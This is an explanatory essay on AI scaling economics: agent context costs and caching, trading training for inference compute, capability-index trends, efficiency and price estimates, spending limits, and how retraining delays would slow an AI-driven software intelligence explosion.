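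Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens of instructions, reasoning and results. The model reads 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second and 100,000 at the hundredth. Over *n* steps the total is

1,000 · n(n + 1)/2,

or 5.05 million tokens for 100 steps, although the agent has added only 100,000. Twice as many steps require almost four times as much reading.

Caching reduces this cost. The provider stores the results of processing the earlier part of the prompt and reuses them at the next step if that part is identical. According to *Prompt Caching in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026), this cuts the cost of input tokens by up to 90% and keeps the growth in total cost closer to linear. The last column of the table assumes that cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price.

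| Steps | Tokens added | Tokens read | Price with caching, in full-price tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50,000 | 1.3 million | 0.17 million |
| 100 | 100,000 | 5.1 million | 0.60 million |
| 200 | 200,000 | 20.1 million | 2.2 million |
| 400 | 400,000 | 80.2 million | 8.4 million |

Caching lowers the price of 100 steps by a factor of about 8.5. But the cost of rereading the history still grows quadratically with the number of steps, so going from 200 to 400 steps multiplies the price by 3.8. After 21 steps, rereading has cost as much as processing the new tokens, and from then on it makes up most of the bill.

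Caching's saving in arithmetic differs from its saving in price. The processor no longer performs about 2N operations on each old token at every step, so this work grows linearly with the number of tokens. It still has to relate each new token to all the earlier ones, and that work remains quadratic. Caching also doesn't enlarge the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one call.

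Bai and colleagues found the same effect in real bills. In their analysis of Claude Sonnet 4.5, cached tokens accounted for the largest share of both tokens and dollars at every stage of the work, even though each one cost far less than a token the model wrote. Input grows quadratically when the history lengthens by a steady amount, although the paper calls this growth "exponential".

An agent can avoid most of this by replacing its history with a summary, a technique called compaction. Suppose it cuts the history to 10,000 tokens whenever it reaches 50,000. It then reads about 30,000 tokens per step on average, however long the task lasts. A thousand steps take about 30 million tokens instead of 500 million, plus the tokens needed to write the summaries. Total reading grows linearly with the number of steps, but the agent may lose a detail it needs later. McFadyen's team used compaction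 whenever a history passed 130,000 tokens.

### Adapting a model through its prompt

A user can also adapt a model by adding a company's manual, worked examples or notes from earlier tasks to the prompt. The weights don't change, so the model keeps what it learned in training, and the user can correct a mistake by editing the text. But the model has to process the added text again for every task, and an agent resends it at every step. A 50,000-token manual adds 5 million input tokens to a 100-step task, doubling the total in the example above.

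Fine-tuning costs money up front. One training pass over the manual uses about as much compute as three readings without caching, but one pass would rarely teach a model the manual reliably. If it took 100 passes, training would cost as much as 300 full-price readings, or 3,000 cached readings at a tenth of the price. A company whose staff consult the manual thousands of times a day could recover that cost quickly, provided the fine-tuned model answers as accurately. Putting the manual in the prompt would be better for someone who needs it for an afternoon or a company that revises it every week.

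### Trading training for inference

The same choice arises for general capability. In 2021, Andy Jones showed that a less-trained program for playing the board game Hex could match a better-trained one by searching further before each move.

In an article on the economics of training a model once and running many copies, Epoch AI writes the exchange as

f(T, I) = f(T/x, I·x^c),

where *T* is training compute, *I* is inference compute and *f* is the resulting output. Dividing training compute by *x* requires multiplying inference compute by x^c. Epoch puts *c* at around 1, with substantial uncertainty, so a tenth of the training compute would need about ten times the inference compute. The exchange can go either way. Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's answers, takes more training and makes each answer cheaper. Generating many answers and choosing the best does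 the opposite.

Epoch also assumes that doubling inference compute doubles output, because it runs twice as many copies of the model. With *c* at 1, output is then proportional to I × T. Doubling both kinds of compute quadruples output, since twice as many copies each use their compute twice as efficiently. The exchange usually holds over only a few orders of magnitude, so this can't continue indefinitely.

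Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, estimated the exchange from public benchmark results. To score 70% on a test of graduate-level science, leading models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300. He describes this as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but it is a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. Inference compute usually rises less than the token count, because a model with less training compute is usually smaller and uses less compute per token. If model size followed the Chinchilla rule, the model would be smaller by a factor of about 3.2, inference compute would rise only 4.5-fold, and *c* would be about 0.7. The models also differed in age and training methods, so the data can support only a rough estimate of *c*, near 1.

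The rate also depends on the task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released together, one trained with nine times the compute of the other. The larger model gained about five times as much per additional token on a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on a test of customer-service work.

### How many uses repay a larger training run

Suppose one model costs T₁ to train and p₁ per answer, while another costs more to train, T₂, and less per answer, p₂. If the answers are equally good, the second model is cheaper overall once the number of uses exceeds

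n = (T₂ − T₁)/(p₁ − p₂).

If a $20 million training run produces a model that costs $1 per answer, and a $200 million run produces one that costs 10 cents per answer, then *c* = 1. The larger run costs $180 million more but saves 90 cents per answer, so it pays for itself after 200 million answers, or 200 days at a million answers a day.

The break-even point is not very sensitive to *c*. It is about 225 million answers if *c* is 0.7 and an answer costs about 20 cents, and about 182 million if *c* is 2 and an answer costs 1 cent. In either case, the first tenfold increase in training removes most of the original $1 cost per answer, so a higher *c* can save little more.

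Each further increase is much harder to justify. A $2 billion run that reduces the price from 10 cents to 1 cent costs $1.8 billion more and saves 9 cents per answer. The extra spending pays for itself after 20 billion answers, 100 times as many as the previous step required.

A developer who can choose any size of run does best somewhere in between. With *c* = 1 and the same starting prices, the total cost of *n* answers is

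T + n · ($20 million × $1)/T,

which is lowest when the developer spends as much on training as on all the answers together. For 200 million answers, that means about $63 million on each, or $126 million in total. Either of the original models would have cost $220 million. With the best training run for each level of demand, the total grows as the square root of the number of answers, so 100 times as many answers cost only ten times as much.

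The balance between spending on training and spending on answers shifts if the extra training is reinforcement learning (RL). By a rough rule from the o1 charts, ten times the RL compute helps about as much as three times as much thinking, which makes *c* about 0.5. If the cost of pre-training is treated as fixed, the cheapest plan then spends half as much on RL as on answers.

The developer therefore has to estimate demand in advance. Only answers requested before a better model replaces this one count towards the 200 million. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given capability falls roughly 5- to 10-fold a year, which may shorten that period. A popular chatbot could still reach the break-even point easily. A laboratory with a thousand difficult research problems would not, but it could pay $1,000 for each answer and spend only $1 million in total.

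## How exponential cost can coexist with steady progress

Epoch AI reports that the best score on its Capabilities Index has risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, in September 2024. The cost of those gains rose much faster. Within each generation of Meta's LLaMA models, scoring ten points higher took roughly ten times the training compute, so a developer with a fixed budget and fixed methods would soon have stopped making progress. Progress stayed steady because higher spending, better hardware and better training methods also multiplied what developers could do each year.

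### A straight line from exponential inputs

Better methods get more out of each operation. Researchers allow for this by multiplying compute by the gain in efficiency since some starting date, and they call the result effective compute. Suppose that capability *P* rises with the logarithm of effective compute *E*:

P = P₀ + k · log₁₀(E/E₀),

where *k* is the number of points gained from a tenfold increase. If effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, then E/E₀ is g^t after *t* years, and

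P = P₀ + k · t · log₁₀(g).

Capability now rises by k · log₁₀(g) points every year for as long as *g* stays the same.

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, and a common estimate is that efficiency grows threefold a year. Together they multiply effective compute by about 15 a year. Dividing a rise of 14 points a year by log₁₀(15), or 1.18, gives a *k* of about 11.9.

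Compute grows because each dollar buys more of it and because developers spend more. *Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much compute each year. For compute to grow fivefold each year, developers have to spend about 3.6 times as much each year.

| Input | Growth per year | Index points per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.7 |
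| Higher spending | 3.6-fold | 6.6 |
| Better methods | 3-fold | 5.7 |
| All three | 15-fold | 14.0 |

If spending stopped growing, compute would grow 1.4-fold a year and effective compute 4.2-fold. The index would then rise by 7.4 points a year, still linearly, but at about half the current rate. If methods also stopped improving, the index would rise by 1.7 points a year, and a gain that now takes one year would take eight years.

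The table illustrates how much of the line would depend on spending if capability followed the logarithm of effective compute. It can't show that this relationship holds, because *k* is set so that the inputs add up to 14 points.

METR's time horizons grew exponentially over the same years, doubling every four to seven months according to METR figures cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). Epoch AI takes the logarithm of the horizon before comparing it with the index, which makes the horizon's growth roughly linear. Each doubling corresponds to about five index points, so the horizon doubles every 4.3 months when the index rises 14 points a year, and would double about every eight months at 7.4 points a year. At either rate, progress looks exponential on the horizon and linear on the index.

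The slope may not stay at 14 points a year. Epoch AI found that models without reasoning training gained only 6 points a year over the same period. More than half of the slope therefore seems to have come with reasoning training, which was new and was cheap mainly because developers had done so little of it before.

Earlier editions of the index also gave GPT-4 a higher score than the latest one does, so subtracting an old score from a new one would give the wrong rate of progress. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a change to the index's statistical method on 4 November 2026. Globaia, a website that republishes the index, gives 122 points for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 174 for the current leader, which averages about 14 points a year if the second figure dates from late 2026.

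### How fast methods improve

The estimate that efficiency roughly triples each year comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others. They compared hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.83 each year.

In the later paper behind the index, Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods multiply effective compute about sixfold a year. Round numbers give a similar result. If gaining ten points takes ten times the effective compute and the best models gain 15 points a year, effective compute must be growing by 10^1.5, or about 32-fold, a year. Compute itself grows fivefold a year, so better methods must account for the remaining factor of about 6.

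That is a reasonable way to estimate efficiency, but using the result to explain why the index rises by 15 points a year would be circular, because the sixfold figure is the value needed to match that rise. The threefold figure comes from separate data, but those data end in 2023 and cover only pre-training.

A third approach is to measure how quickly other developers catch up. An informal analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 identified the least training compute that any model had used to reach each of several benchmark scores, then calculated how fast that minimum fell. The median rate across the scores was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Individual rates ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold, so neither summary figure is very reliable.

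Catching up is also easier than being first. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one, but only after someone has paid to train the large one. Newer models may also have been trained on more of the test questions, or trained to reason longer before answering, which moves some of the cost from training to use. A 60-fold fall in the cost of matching last year's model therefore doesn't mean that methods at the frontier improve 60-fold a year.

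The table repeats the calculation for each estimate, with the index rising by 14 points a year before compute growth slows.

| Efficiency gain per year | What the estimate measures | Points per tenfold effective compute | Points per year if compute grows 1.4-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Pre-training methods, 2012–2023 | 11.9 | 7.4 |
| 6-fold | Rise in capability beyond what compute explains | 9.5 | 8.8 |
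| 16-fold | Catching up, 2023–2025, median | 7.4 | 9.9 |
| 60-fold | Catching up, 2023–2025, weighted average | 5.7 | 10.9 |

The more of the past rise someone credits to methods, the less a freeze in spending appears to matter. The last two rows use a catch-up rate in place of the rate of progress at the frontier, so they probably understate the slowdown. Tadepalli also finds that published estimates of efficiency differ by an order of magnitude. Which estimate a forecaster uses is therefore the most important assumption in the forecast, even if the forecaster doesn't say what that estimate measures.

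### Cheaper at every level, or a gentler curve

All of these calculations assume that better methods cut the cost of every level of capability by the same factor. Ord takes this view in his argument about poor returns to scale, where efficiency gains lower the constant in the cost formula but don't change the exponent.

The difference matters more with each further improvement. Suppose that halving the reducible loss takes 50 times the compute. A method that is three times as efficient cuts the compute for every halving to a third, but each halving still takes 50 times as much as the last. A method that reduces the factor from 50 to 25 cuts the compute needed for one halving to a half, for two to a quarter, and for three to an eighth.

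In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested which kind of gain past methods had produced. They trained small language models of two designs, the LSTM and the Transformer. The LSTM is an older network that reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, underlies GPT and most of its rivals.

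The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale because the new design had changed the exponent relating loss to compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to bring the loss within 3.4 of its floor, and 29 times as much to bring it within 2.5.

The researchers then took a modern Transformer and undid several later changes, such as how it represents word order and how it keeps the numbers inside the network within a stable range. The older version needed more compute, but by about the same factor at every scale. They also compared two common procedures for adjusting the weights and found a similar result, so these improvements had lowered only the constant.

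They were also modest, and most saved less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains, including the move from the LSTM, predicted a 21.7-fold gain on a small model, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. The improvements overlapped, as did the tools and prompts that Davidson's team surveyed.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these results to the compute of leading models in 2023:

| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale | Kind of gain |
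|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352-fold | Grows with scale |
| Dividing compute better between model size and text | 3.7-fold | Grows with scale |
| All the other changes counted | 2.6-fold | About the same at every scale |
| Together | about 3,360-fold | |

On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes account for 88% of the total. Spread over the eleven years from 2012, the total comes to about 2.1-fold a year. The paper compares this with the 2024 study's 2.83-fold a year, but that study's total of 22,000-fold comes to only 2.5-fold a year over the same eleven years, so the two rates are closer than the paper's comparison suggests.

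The figure of 352 rests on a very long extrapolation. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters and, by the Chinchilla rule, would take about 10¹⁷ FLOP to train. The paper's 2023 compute level is about 130,000 times higher. A small error in either exponent would greatly change the result, and the paper acknowledges that an LSTM with better settings might have scaled better.

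If efficiency depends on scale, the rate of progress depends on which older model is used as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger models that use a mixture of experts, in which only some of the sub-networks work on each token. The efficiency of these models grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs trained on the same compute, but stays at about twice that of ordinary Transformers, a growth rate of zero. The advantage over LSTMs keeps growing without any new invention as long as developers train larger models, because LSTMs fall further behind with each increase in scale.

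Ord's rule therefore holds for most of the changes since 2017 that the team tested, but fails for the biggest step. Something similar could happen again. The paper cites a 2022 study by Sorscher and others in which discarding uninformative training data well enough made the error fall exponentially with the amount of data, instead of as a power law. In practice, most of the older web datasets the paper mentions were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency. Developers have known since 2017 how valuable a better exponent would be, but they have mostly found better constants since then, at least among published methods.

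These findings make the 7.4 points a year in the first table look optimistic. That figure assumed that methods would keep improving threefold a year after compute growth had slowed. If part of the past improvement came from using scale-dependent methods at ever larger scales, that part would slow along with compute growth. In the extreme case where no other gains remained, the index would rise by only 1.7 points a year. The actual rate would probably be well above that, because reinforcement learning and better training data have brought gains that these experiments didn't cover.

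### Falling prices and rising bills

The prices users pay show the same mixture of exponential cost and steady improvement. Epoch AI gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to do the same. Each token cost more, so the total price fell only about threefold. At that rate, it would fall about fivefold in a year.

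*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found the same kind of decline over a wider range of models. The researchers calculated the price of running whole tests of science, mathematics and programming from archived token prices and the number of tokens each model used. Among the models that offered the best score at a given price, the price of reaching a fixed score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. The programming figure is much less certain because it is based on only 19 models.

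They then tried to isolate the part of the price decline due to better methods. Because anyone can run an open-weight model, competition should keep its price close to the cost of the hardware. They divided the price decline for open models by the fall in hardware prices, which left a factor of about 3 a year. This resembles the threefold estimate for pre-training, but it measures the cost of using a model.

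Meanwhile, the price of running the best models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because they were larger and did more reasoning. With the price of running the test held constant, scores on the science test improved at only about half the usual rate. On the programming and mathematics tests, higher spending explained much less of the improvement.

The price of a fixed level of capability can fall while bills rise, because the bills are for increasingly capable models. For example, the price of a fixed capability could fall fivefold each year while each year's best model costs three times as much to run as the previous year's best did at release.

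| Level of capability | Price in year 0 | Price in year 1 | Price in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of year 0 | $1.00 | $0.20 | $0.04 |
| Best of year 1 | – | $3.00 | $0.60 |
| Best of year 2 | – | – | $9.00 |

Along each row, AI rapidly becomes cheaper for the user, but a user who always buys the best model pays $1, then $3, then $9. In the last column, running costs grow exponentially, with each year's worth of progress costing 15 times as much to run as the one before it.

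In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated an even faster decline of 13-fold a year. But Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline. Zhu built the kind of index that statistical agencies use for computers, where a regression estimates how much buyers pay for extra quality and that amount is removed from the price. The quality-adjusted price of a token fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, between January 2025 and July 2026, but it didn't fall at all in the first seven months of 2026.

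The gap arises partly because Zhu's index covers all the models on sale, while the faster estimates follow the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score. That difference can't explain the whole gap, because the lowest price among Zhu's more capable models also fell by only 37% to 57% a year, depending on the threshold. A price per token also doesn't reflect changes in the number of tokens a task takes. In the FrontierMath example, the price per token rose about threefold while the price of the result fell.

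The price of a completed task would settle the matter, but Zhu could not determine whether it had fallen. The data had one token count per model, taken in mid-2026, and covered only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch AI's 13-fold estimate. List prices also leave out the discounts that large customers negotiate.

Zhu found that six of the ten benchmarks anchoring the capability scale showed signs that newer models might have trained on the questions. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models, but it changed the spacing between them. The extra price associated with each step in capability fell by about half, and under one method the estimated price decline fell from 59% a year to 32%. Any claim about how cost grows with capability depends on that spacing, as does the claim that the frontier has advanced in a straight line.

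### Hardware that may stop improving

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist who works on making models run on less hardware, argues in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) that improvements in processors no longer offset the exponential cost of progress. Dan Fu, another computer scientist, replies that developers still waste much of their chips' capacity, and that today's models were trained on older, smaller clusters than those now entering service.

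In the first table, cheaper hardware never offset the exponential cost. When the compute a dollar buys grows 1.4-fold a year, it takes almost seven years to grow tenfold. Cheaper hardware contributed 1.7 of the 14 points, and higher spending contributed almost four times as much. Even if Dettmers is entirely right about processors, the index would at first rise only about an eighth more slowly. The loss would become serious once spending stopped growing, because cheaper hardware would then be the only source of extra compute.

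The price of computing power kept falling through the chips of 2026. Nesov compares training systems built around Nvidia's H100 with systems built around its successor, Blackwell. For the same number of 16-bit operations per second, the newer system cost about half as much two years later, so the price fell by a factor of about 1.4 each year. This comparison doesn't count any gain from using less precise numbers.

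Counting operations can also understate how much better hardware has become at running agents, which depends heavily on memory and on communication between chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw compute. However, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that memory, which faster arithmetic does not make cheaper, rose from 52% of the component cost of AI chips in early 2024 to 63%.

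Fu is probably right that developers waste capacity, but using it better would help only once. Nesov assumes that a training run uses 40% of its processors' theoretical speed, so even perfect use would provide only 2.5 times the compute. In the illustration, that is worth about five index points, or four months of progress at the recent rate. The larger clusters matter more, but they come mostly from spending more.

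### Whether the value keeps up with the cost

Sam Altman accepts that intelligence grows only with the logarithm of resources, but he still expects investment to continue. In *Three Observations*, he claimed that the social and economic value of each step in intelligence grows faster than exponentially. If each step costs ten times as much as the last and is worth more than ten times as much, a company should keep paying. But Altman offered no measurements, and he runs a company that needs a great deal of investment.

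*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) examines what would have to be true for current spending to make sense. It considers a company with no competitors that sells tokens from its own model. The model is useless to each potential customer until it reaches the quality that customer needs. As quality rises, more customers are willing to buy, and the company can charge more.

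The result depends on how quickly customers' willingness to pay grows with quality. Hao and Merrill start by assuming that the price customers would pay rises with the logarithm of quality. Under that assumption, training budgets have grown faster than a profit-seeking company would choose. For the observed growth to be profitable, the price has to rise roughly as the 0.77th power of quality, so that doubling the quality raises the price by about 70%. That is close to the fastest increase they allow, in which price rises in proportion to quality.

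Even this test is lenient, because their formulas give upper limits on what the company would spend. A rough calculation from the same model shows that the condition is hard to meet. A better model sells more tokens at a higher price, so revenue rises as about the square of the price, or the 1.5th power of quality. Training cost rises as roughly the 6.7th power of quality, so revenue can't keep up for long at fixed hardware prices. Hao and Merrill find that current trends stop being profitable if hardware stops improving or the company runs out of training text.

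Their model can't refute Altman's claim because it assumes that value rises no faster than quality. It also defines quality as the inverse of prediction loss, the same measure Ord used to get his 20th power. But buyers pay for finished work, and a small fall in loss may enable an AI model to finish a job. The calculation does show that the spending pays off only if value grows far faster than this measure of quality.

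A higher index score doesn't guarantee that kind of value. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work. The six included the top two models on its index, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, but none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### When spending stops growing

Nesov emphasises money as the limit. He estimates that the largest training systems grew from about 24,000 chips for GPT-4 in 2022 to between 400,000 and 500,000 much faster chips in 2026. Their total computing speed rose about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55-fold a year, which is slower than the fivefold annual growth in training compute that Epoch AI reports. Training compute can grow faster than computing speed because training runs can also lengthen or make better use of their chips.

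| Year | Cost of the largest training system |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | $22–28 billion |
| 2028, if the trend continues | $140 billion |
| 2030, if the trend continues | $770 billion |

Nesov considers the 2028 system barely plausible and the 2030 system out of reach unless AI has become an enormous commercial success by then. Once spending levels off, compute grows only as fast as hardware gets cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year. Training compute would have grown about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, and growing that much again would take until about 2050.

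Training text would run short at about the same time. Mixture-of-experts models save compute but need more text per active parameter. Nesov suggests that a very sparse one might do best with 240 tokens per active parameter, twelve times the Chinchilla ratio. At that ratio, a training run on the 2026 system would need 400 trillion tokens, more than the estimated 240 trillion in all of Common Crawl before 2023. A run on the 2028 system would need 1,400 trillion.

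Since Nesov wrote this in 2025, spending has grown faster than the 2.35-fold a year he assumed, which brings any ceiling on spending closer. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $40 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If Anthropic kept to that trend, its annual rate would pass $150 billion in late 2027 and $600 billion in late 2028. These sums cover all of a company's computing, including serving customers, so they aren't directly comparable with the price of one training system.

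Financing already shows some signs of strain. In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep expanding at the same rate. In an August case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI nevertheless concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute. The two findings are compatible, but neither provides much evidence about 2028.

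Replies to Nesov's post mostly dispute the size of the slowdown. One points out that Nvidia's large profit margins would shrink if demand stopped growing, so the same budget would buy more compute. Nesov answers that removing avoidable margins might save at most 60% of a system's cost. At 1.4-fold growth a year, that saving equals less than three years of growth out of more than twenty. Another reply, based on the supply of chips instead of money, projects that production will keep growing about 1.3-fold a year and chips will improve 1.2-fold a year, so compute would grow 1.56-fold a year.

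In the illustration with threefold efficiency, those two rates give similar results, with 1.4-fold growth adding 7.4 index points a year and 1.56-fold growth adding 8.0. How fast methods improve after compute growth slows matters much more, and that depends partly on whether AI systems can take over enough of the research to speed it up.

A slowdown in compute growth would also take time to affect progress. One commenter expects that developers will need a few years to learn to use their largest systems well, and that research will slow only gradually as the same hardware yields fewer new ideas. If compute growth fell sharply by 2029, they would not expect obviously slower progress until 2031 or 2032. The index could therefore keep rising in a straight line for two or three years after the slowdown.

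## Retraining when AI does the research

AI systems have begun to do some of the research that improves training methods. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite Anthropic's report that its systems completed 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. If AI systems eventually do all of this work, each improvement could bring the next one sooner, even without new processors. Researchers call this kind of accelerating progress a software intelligence explosion.

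An AI system might invent a better training method in a day, but the method makes no difference until a developer has trained a model with it, and a leading model takes about three months to train. Tom Davidson, who also led the survey of gains from tools and prompts, estimated this delay in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), which he calls a rough research note.

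### How progress could accelerate

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, explain the feedback loop with a toy example. One AI researcher runs on a fixed stock of processors and writes one paper a month. After two papers, it needs only half as much compute to run, so the same processors can run two researchers. The next doubling of efficiency is harder and takes three papers, but two researchers write those in a month and a half. The one after that takes 4.5 papers, which four researchers write in just over a month. Each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last, so in theory infinitely many doublings fit into eight months.

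If the second doubling takes six papers instead of three, and the third takes 18, the doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months. Progress slows down even though the workforce still doubles each time. Progress accelerates only if the research needed for each doubling grows by less than a factor of two.

Eth and Davidson measure this with a number *r*, the returns to software research. It is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far. They count any improvement as a doubling if it adds as much to the output of AI researchers as doubling their efficiency would. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, by a workforce twice as large. If *r* is above 1, the pace of progress doubles after

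r/(r − 1)

doublings of software.

| *r* | Research needed, relative to the previous doubling | Time needed, relative to the previous doubling | Software doublings before the pace doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.69 | 1.35 | Never; progress slows |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | Never; the pace is constant |
| 1.25 | 1.74 | 0.87 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 1.59 | 0.79 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.26 | 0.63 | 1.5 |

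Davidson's central estimate is five doublings, though he thinks it could be as low as two or higher than ten. Five corresponds to an *r* of 1.25, not far above the point where acceleration stops. Researchers estimate *r* by comparing growth in software efficiency with growth in the number of researchers. Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research, but the 90% ranges for two of them extend below 1.

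### One extra doubling

Davidson first works out the effect of retraining without a simulation. He treats progress as a cycle with two steps, research and then training, so doubling the pace means halving the time for both. Five doublings of software halve the research time. The developer uses a sixth doubling to train an equally capable model with half the compute, which halves the training time. Doubling the pace therefore takes six software doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

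Retraining adds one to the number of software doublings needed to double the pace of progress. The addition is the same whatever the original number, so it matters most where progress would otherwise accelerate fastest. In the extreme case, research has no diminishing returns, so each doubling of software takes the same amount of research as the last. The pace would then double with every doubling of software, but retraining raises that to two doublings.

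Software and the pace are related by a power law. If the pace doubles with every five doublings of software, software has to improve as the fifth power of the pace, and retraining raises the exponent to six. In the extreme case, retraining turns a linear relation into a quadratic one.

| Software doublings before the pace doubles, without and with retraining | Software improvement for ten times the pace, without retraining | With retraining |
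|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 2 and 3 | 100-fold | 1,000-fold |
| 5 and 6 | 100,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold |

Retraining multiplies the required improvement by ten in every row, because the training run has to become ten times shorter. Nobody knows whether software can improve a millionfold on fixed hardware. Chan and colleagues accept that *r* must eventually fall below 1 as progress approaches computational and physical limits.

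Davidson's own forecast leaves out training time. They calculate that progress would become ten times faster within about 17 months of full automation, and their figures imply that the pace doubles after every 2.6 doublings of software. Adding their extra doubling for training raises the 2.6 to 3.6 and stretches the 17 months to about 23. The starting figures are probably optimistic, because they imply that twice as many researchers would produce 2.6 times as much. Economists usually expect less than twice as much, since researchers duplicate some of one another's work.

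### From five months to sixteen

Davidson's second method uses two spreadsheet models. Both assume that a system that can do all AI research has just finished training, using 10²⁹ FLOP over 100 days, and that software is already improving about ten times as fast as in 2025, doubling roughly every month. In the first model, every new algorithm immediately makes the system more productive at research. In the second, half the compute goes to research and half to further training, and the system's research productivity rises in proportion to the total effective compute used to train it.

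The second version starts slowly because the original run accounts for so much of that total. After 60 days, each training operation is four times as effective as it was at the start. But half the compute for 60 days is equivalent to only 30 days of the original run, so even with better algorithms the total has risen by 60%. The total is 2.5 times the original by day 100 and 13 times by day 200. Davidson gives 100 times for day 200 in his text, which doesn't match his table.

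The next table shows how long each version takes to reach infinite capability. In practice, some limit would stop progress sooner, so the times are useful mainly for comparison.

| Software doublings before the pace doubles | Without retraining | With a 100-day first run | With a 30-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
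| 2 | 3 months | 10 months | – |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

The process takes more than three times as long with a 100-day run, and two to two and a half times as long with a 30-day run. Progress still accelerates in every case. Davidson concludes that an explosion lasting less than ten months is unlikely unless training runs have become much shorter before it starts, or improvements that need no new run are large.

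### Why one delay is 20% and the other threefold

The two methods differ in how long a training run takes once research is ten times faster. In the first calculation, developers shorten their runs gradually as research speeds up, so a 100-day run has already shrunk to ten days by then. The spreadsheets start at the faster pace with a run that still takes 100 days.

Suppose a developer releases a new model every 12 months, after nine months of research and three of training. If research becomes ten times faster, the cycle falls to 3.9 months, which is only about three times faster, because training still takes three months. If the developer also shortens training tenfold, the cycle falls to 1.2 months, a tenth of its original length.

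Which result is more realistic depends on how suddenly automation arrives. The rise in Anthropic's figures suggests that developers will have some warning, but a jump from 1% to 26% in five months leaves little time to redesign training. A developer who uses better algorithms to finish a run sooner also gives up the more capable model that a full-length run would have produced, and a competitor might choose the full-length run. The 30-day results seem a reasonable middle case.

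### Can training keep getting shorter?

Davidson assumes that a developer can spread training over enough processors that halving the computation halves the time. He warns that retraining could delay progress much more if this assumption is wrong. Training adjusts the weights many times, and each adjustment starts from the result of the previous one. Extra processors can speed up each adjustment, but they have to exchange results before the next one begins.

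Suppose that 10 of the 100 days cannot be shortened. Doubling efficiency once reduces the run to 55 days, doubling it twice to about 33, and doubling it three times to about 21, but further improvement cannot bring it below 10.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time for one trip round the feedback loop the generation time. He shows that if the generation time can't fall below some fixed length, capability can't reach infinity in a finite time, however much each improvement adds, because only finitely many improvements fit into any finite period. If each trip multiplies capability by the same factor, growth speeds up until the generation time reaches its minimum, and is exponential from then on.

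Even if the generation time falls towards zero, it may not fall fast enough to fit infinitely many generations into a finite time. Generations lasting 1 month, 1/2 a month, 1/4 of a month and so on would take two months in total, but generations lasting 1 month, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on would take forever. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can fall arbitrarily close to zero. His argument rules out the infinite endpoint in Davidson's spreadsheets, but it leaves room for very fast progress, such as a steady tenfold speed-up that brings ten years of progress every year.

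The equal division of compute is also doubtful. Davidson says all the compute goes to research in the version without retraining, yet he also reports that both versions start at the same pace. If the version without retraining had twice as much compute for research, it would finish in about half the time, and the delay would be closer to sixfold. His threefold figure therefore seems to measure only how long training takes, and not the research lost by using compute for training.

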